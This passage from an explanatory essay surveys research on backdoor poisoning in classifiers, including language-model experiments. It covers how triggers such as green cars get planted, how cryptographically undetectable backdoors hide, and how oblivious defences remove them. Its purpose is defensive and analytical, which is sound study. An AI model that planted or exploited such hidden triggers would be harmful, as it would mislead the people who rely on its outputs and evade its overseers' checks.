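However, the assumption compares the trigger with other features that appear in the same number of images, and those features are also stronger. For a trigger in 30 images, they include rare breeds and unusual models of aircraft, which a network also has to learn from a few examples. The smallest attack in the tests used about 750 poisoned images, 25 times as many as the green-car attack. Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 to catch 30 green cars would also discard nearly 5,000 clean images, perhaps including many of the rare ones most useful for training the model.

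### Does the model have room for a backdoor?

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a type of model can contain a backdoor. They study problems with two labels, where the learner chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker adds mislabeled examples that contain the trigger. The trigger must not change the true label of an ordinary input.

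Their answer depends on memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. It measures how much capacity the model has left after learning its task.

A simple model might use two numbers to separate cars from frogs. The first, x₁, is +1 for a car and −1 for a frog, and the second, x₂, is 1 for a green object and 0 otherwise. The model answers "car" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If nothing in the ordinary data is green, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −3) give the same answers on all ordinary inputs, but a green car scores 1 with the first pair and −2 with the second. The model can therefore learn one backdoor without changing its answers on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can plant it by adding green cars labeled "frog" to the training data. If the model did not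 take x₂ as an input, it could not learn this backdoor.

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists whenever the capacity for the available triggers is at least one, and that no attack can meet their definition of success when it is zero. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, which is consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found in language models. If ordinary data vary in only s directions, a linear model with d inputs has a capacity of at least d − s for added patterns. Large neural networks presumably have ample capacity too, though the theorems do not calculate how much.

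Semantic triggers fit this theory badly because they occur in ordinary data. Suppose one ordinary image in 1,700 shows a green car. The weights (1, −3) now misclassify some ordinary inputs, so the capacity for this trigger falls to zero, even though those weights are still right on more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs. Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that don't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a rare semantic backdoor reduces it slightly.

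The theorem also assumes that the attacker only adds examples. In City B, the attacker instead relabelled every green car in the training set, so no correctly labelled green cars remained to contradict the false labels.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Models can also develop trigger-like weaknesses through normal training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022) downloaded 56 ordinary models, mostly for images and text. They searched each one for fixed changes that would make it misclassify many inputs, and counted a change only if it was no larger than the trigger in a comparable planted attack. They found at least one such accidental backdoor in every model and 315 in total, compared with 65 found by the best existing scanner.

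One patch of about 22 × 22 pixels made a standard ImageNet network assign 94% of 50,000 test photographs to the same wrong class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed the output of a film review classifier on 90% of the test reviews.

Some of these are less convincing than others. The composite changes, which replace half of a picture with part of another, worked almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 models, but "airplane" is a reasonable answer for a picture that is half airplane. The researchers also had to search for the changes, whereas a green car can activate a planted backdoor without any search.

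Most of the accidental backdoors probably come from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three networks, then tried them on other networks with different designs but the same training images. Most of the triggers still succeeded over 70% of the time. Retraining on the same data is therefore unlikely to remove the backdoors.

### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

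Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit accidental and planted backdoors equally well. An owner who only wants a car's colour to stop affecting the answer has little reason to care how the association arose, but does need to know whether it is correct. Removing it would repair the model in City B but damage the one in City A. The hat association is harmful even if nobody planted it, because it leads the model to mistake a dog in a hat for a cat.

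Intent matters more for what the owner does next. If a supplier poisoned the data, it may have tampered with other examples and may change tactics in response to a defence. An attacker also knows the trigger in advance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, and contrasts them with natural weaknesses, which anyone can look for. This difference matters less for a semantic trigger such as a green car, because any driver of one can activate the backdoor without a key.

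The cause of a backdoor also affects which repairs work. ANP and NAD, which had disabled some of Sun and colleagues' semantic backdoors, did little against accidental ones when Tao and colleagues tried them. Retraining a network to resist the patches Tao and colleagues had found cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 93% to 91%, but composite triggers still worked every time. Newer repairs have not necessarily closed this gap. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which describes a way to remove a known backdoor from a language model, lists naturally occurring behaviour among the cases its experiments do not represent.

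### Trusted images and trusted sources

The first premise no longer holds if the owner has a trusted set of clean images, because these provide evidence from outside the suspect data. In City B, a trusted photograph of a green private car would expose the false association. If one image in 1,700 shows a green car, the owner needs about 5,100 random images for a 95% chance of having at least one. The owner must also notice the error, which could easily look like an ordinary mistake.

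Clean images help a defender identify a backdoor even when none contains the trigger, if the defender assumes that backdoors leave a recognisable mark inside the model. SODA looks for a class with an unusual pattern of weights. EX-RAY, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares a trigger's internal features with those that separate clean images of two classes. The models in the two cities are identical, so EX-RAY could give different results only if the owners supplied different clean images.

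Records of where each example came from also go beyond the first premise. If City A's labels came from a licensing office and City B's 30 green cars all came from one contractor, the two datasets would no longer look the same to their owners. These records can narrow the search, but an honest contractor working near the green company's garage might supply the same photographs. The records also let the owner count suppliers in a poison-count certificate.

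Berta and colleagues compare a model with copies trained on trusted data using a trusted recipe. This can reveal what a company added during training, but if the data already link green with hire cars, the copies will learn the link too.

### Writing down what may affect the label

An owner could reject the third premise by deciding in advance that colour must not affect the label. The response is then the same in both cities, whoever created the association. City A's owner would knowingly give up a useful clue.

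Manoj and Blum give a formal version of this approach. Their learner receives a list of changes that never alter the true label, and counts a training example as wrong if any listed change leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose the list includes changing a car's colour, and the training set contains a poisoned example of a green car labelled "frog" and a clean example of the same kind of car in red, labelled "car". Recolouring turns one into the other, so no model can satisfy both labels. With enough data, the learner either finds a classifier that resists every listed change or rejects the training set as corrupted.

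In trials on handwritten digits, this stricter training error rose with the share of poisoned examples. Thirty green cars among 50,000 images would raise it by only about 0.06 percentage points, which an owner might not notice. The resulting classifier could still be safe, because a model that ignores colour cannot fit the false labels.

Under the same assumptions, Manoj and Blum prove that filtering out poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems, so a better training method does not avoid the difficulty of filtering. If poison makes up at most a third of the data, a method that deletes enough of it while keeping almost all the clean examples also yields a classifier that resists the listed triggers on new inputs, roughly by training on what remains. Conversely, a method that can learn such a classifier despite a given share of poison also yields a filter for about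 half that share, roughly by using the classifier to find suspicious labels.

The list has to be correct and complete. If it omits sunglasses, the method gives no protection against them, and if it includes a change that alters the true label, the model will learn to ignore something important.

### How well can an attacker hide a trigger?

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor more thoroughly than one who only poisons data. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that, in some networks, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the model's weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof covers only single-layer networks with random weights from a known distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides guarantees for deep networks.

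Backdoors planted by poisoning are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks where the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. These attacks succeed only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from that data. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without, can therefore repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the rule.

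Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a fully random key.

The defender still has to get the labelled examples, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem. Someone who could collect 30 pictures that activate a green-car backdoor would probably notice the colour without any reconstruction. The theorem is more useful for triggers that people cannot easily describe, such as a subtle writing style.

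### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Using such a method, like using a written rule, means rejecting the third premise, because the method treats the model the same way whatever its history.

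The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, so results wrap around after 99, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 12 and 30 safely, we can pick a random number, such as 57, and use the program to compute 12 + 57, which is 69, and 30 − 57, which wraps around to 73. We then use it to add 69 and 73, which wraps around to 42, the right answer. All three steps are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

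For a model that predicts a number, the corresponding method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input. It fits a line to the model's predictions at those points and extends it to estimate the output at the suspicious input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each random point follows the distribution of ordinary inputs, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the points. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, uses only inputs close to the suspicious one, where the attacker may control every prediction.

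This works only if the true labels follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds:

- **Nearly linear functions.** The basic method needs no labelled data, but errors can grow by a factor of 20n for an input of n numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the model would have to be about 61,000 times as precise on typical inputs as the owner needs the final answer to be. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a better method that also uses labelled samples makes the errors grow a little more slowly, roughly in proportion to n to the power 0.9 instead of n.
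- **Nearly polynomial functions.** The method fits a curve through more points. The possible error grows very quickly with the degree of the polynomial.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These take yes-or-no inputs and are sums of simple terms, none of which has a very small weight. They include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

In the Fourier-heavy case, the owner gets a whole clean model. A backdoored model that is accurate on average must still contain every important term, so the method finds those terms by querying the model. It then estimates their weights from trusted labelled samples, so nothing of the backdoor remains. For a rule that outputs "yes" only if two particular inputs are both "yes", every weight is 0.5 in size, and the guarantee applies if the model's error rate is at most (0.5/12)², or about 0.17%. A trigger consisting of one exact combination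 of ten other inputs would affect about 0.1% of cases, so the method could remove it.

The proofs assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed. In the yes-or-no case, for example, every combination must be equally likely. Photographs are not distributed this way, since uniformly random pixels look like static. The results therefore do not yet cover image classifiers or a trigger such as a green car.

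The only security assumption is that nature, not the attacker, determines the true labels and the distribution of inputs. The method's answers are then guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially independent of the backdoor, but they can still be wrong on individual inputs. For example, if green cars were a rare exception to a simple rule, the method could apply the rule to them in both cities, correcting the model in City B and introducing an error in City A.

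Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, removing a backdoor by querying the model is no easier than learning from scratch, so a defence that aims to do better must assume some structure in the labels. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) instead studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. In that setting, defence is exactly as hard as learning if computing power is unlimited. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for types of model complex enough for their workings to be hidden, as they are in deliberately scrambled code.
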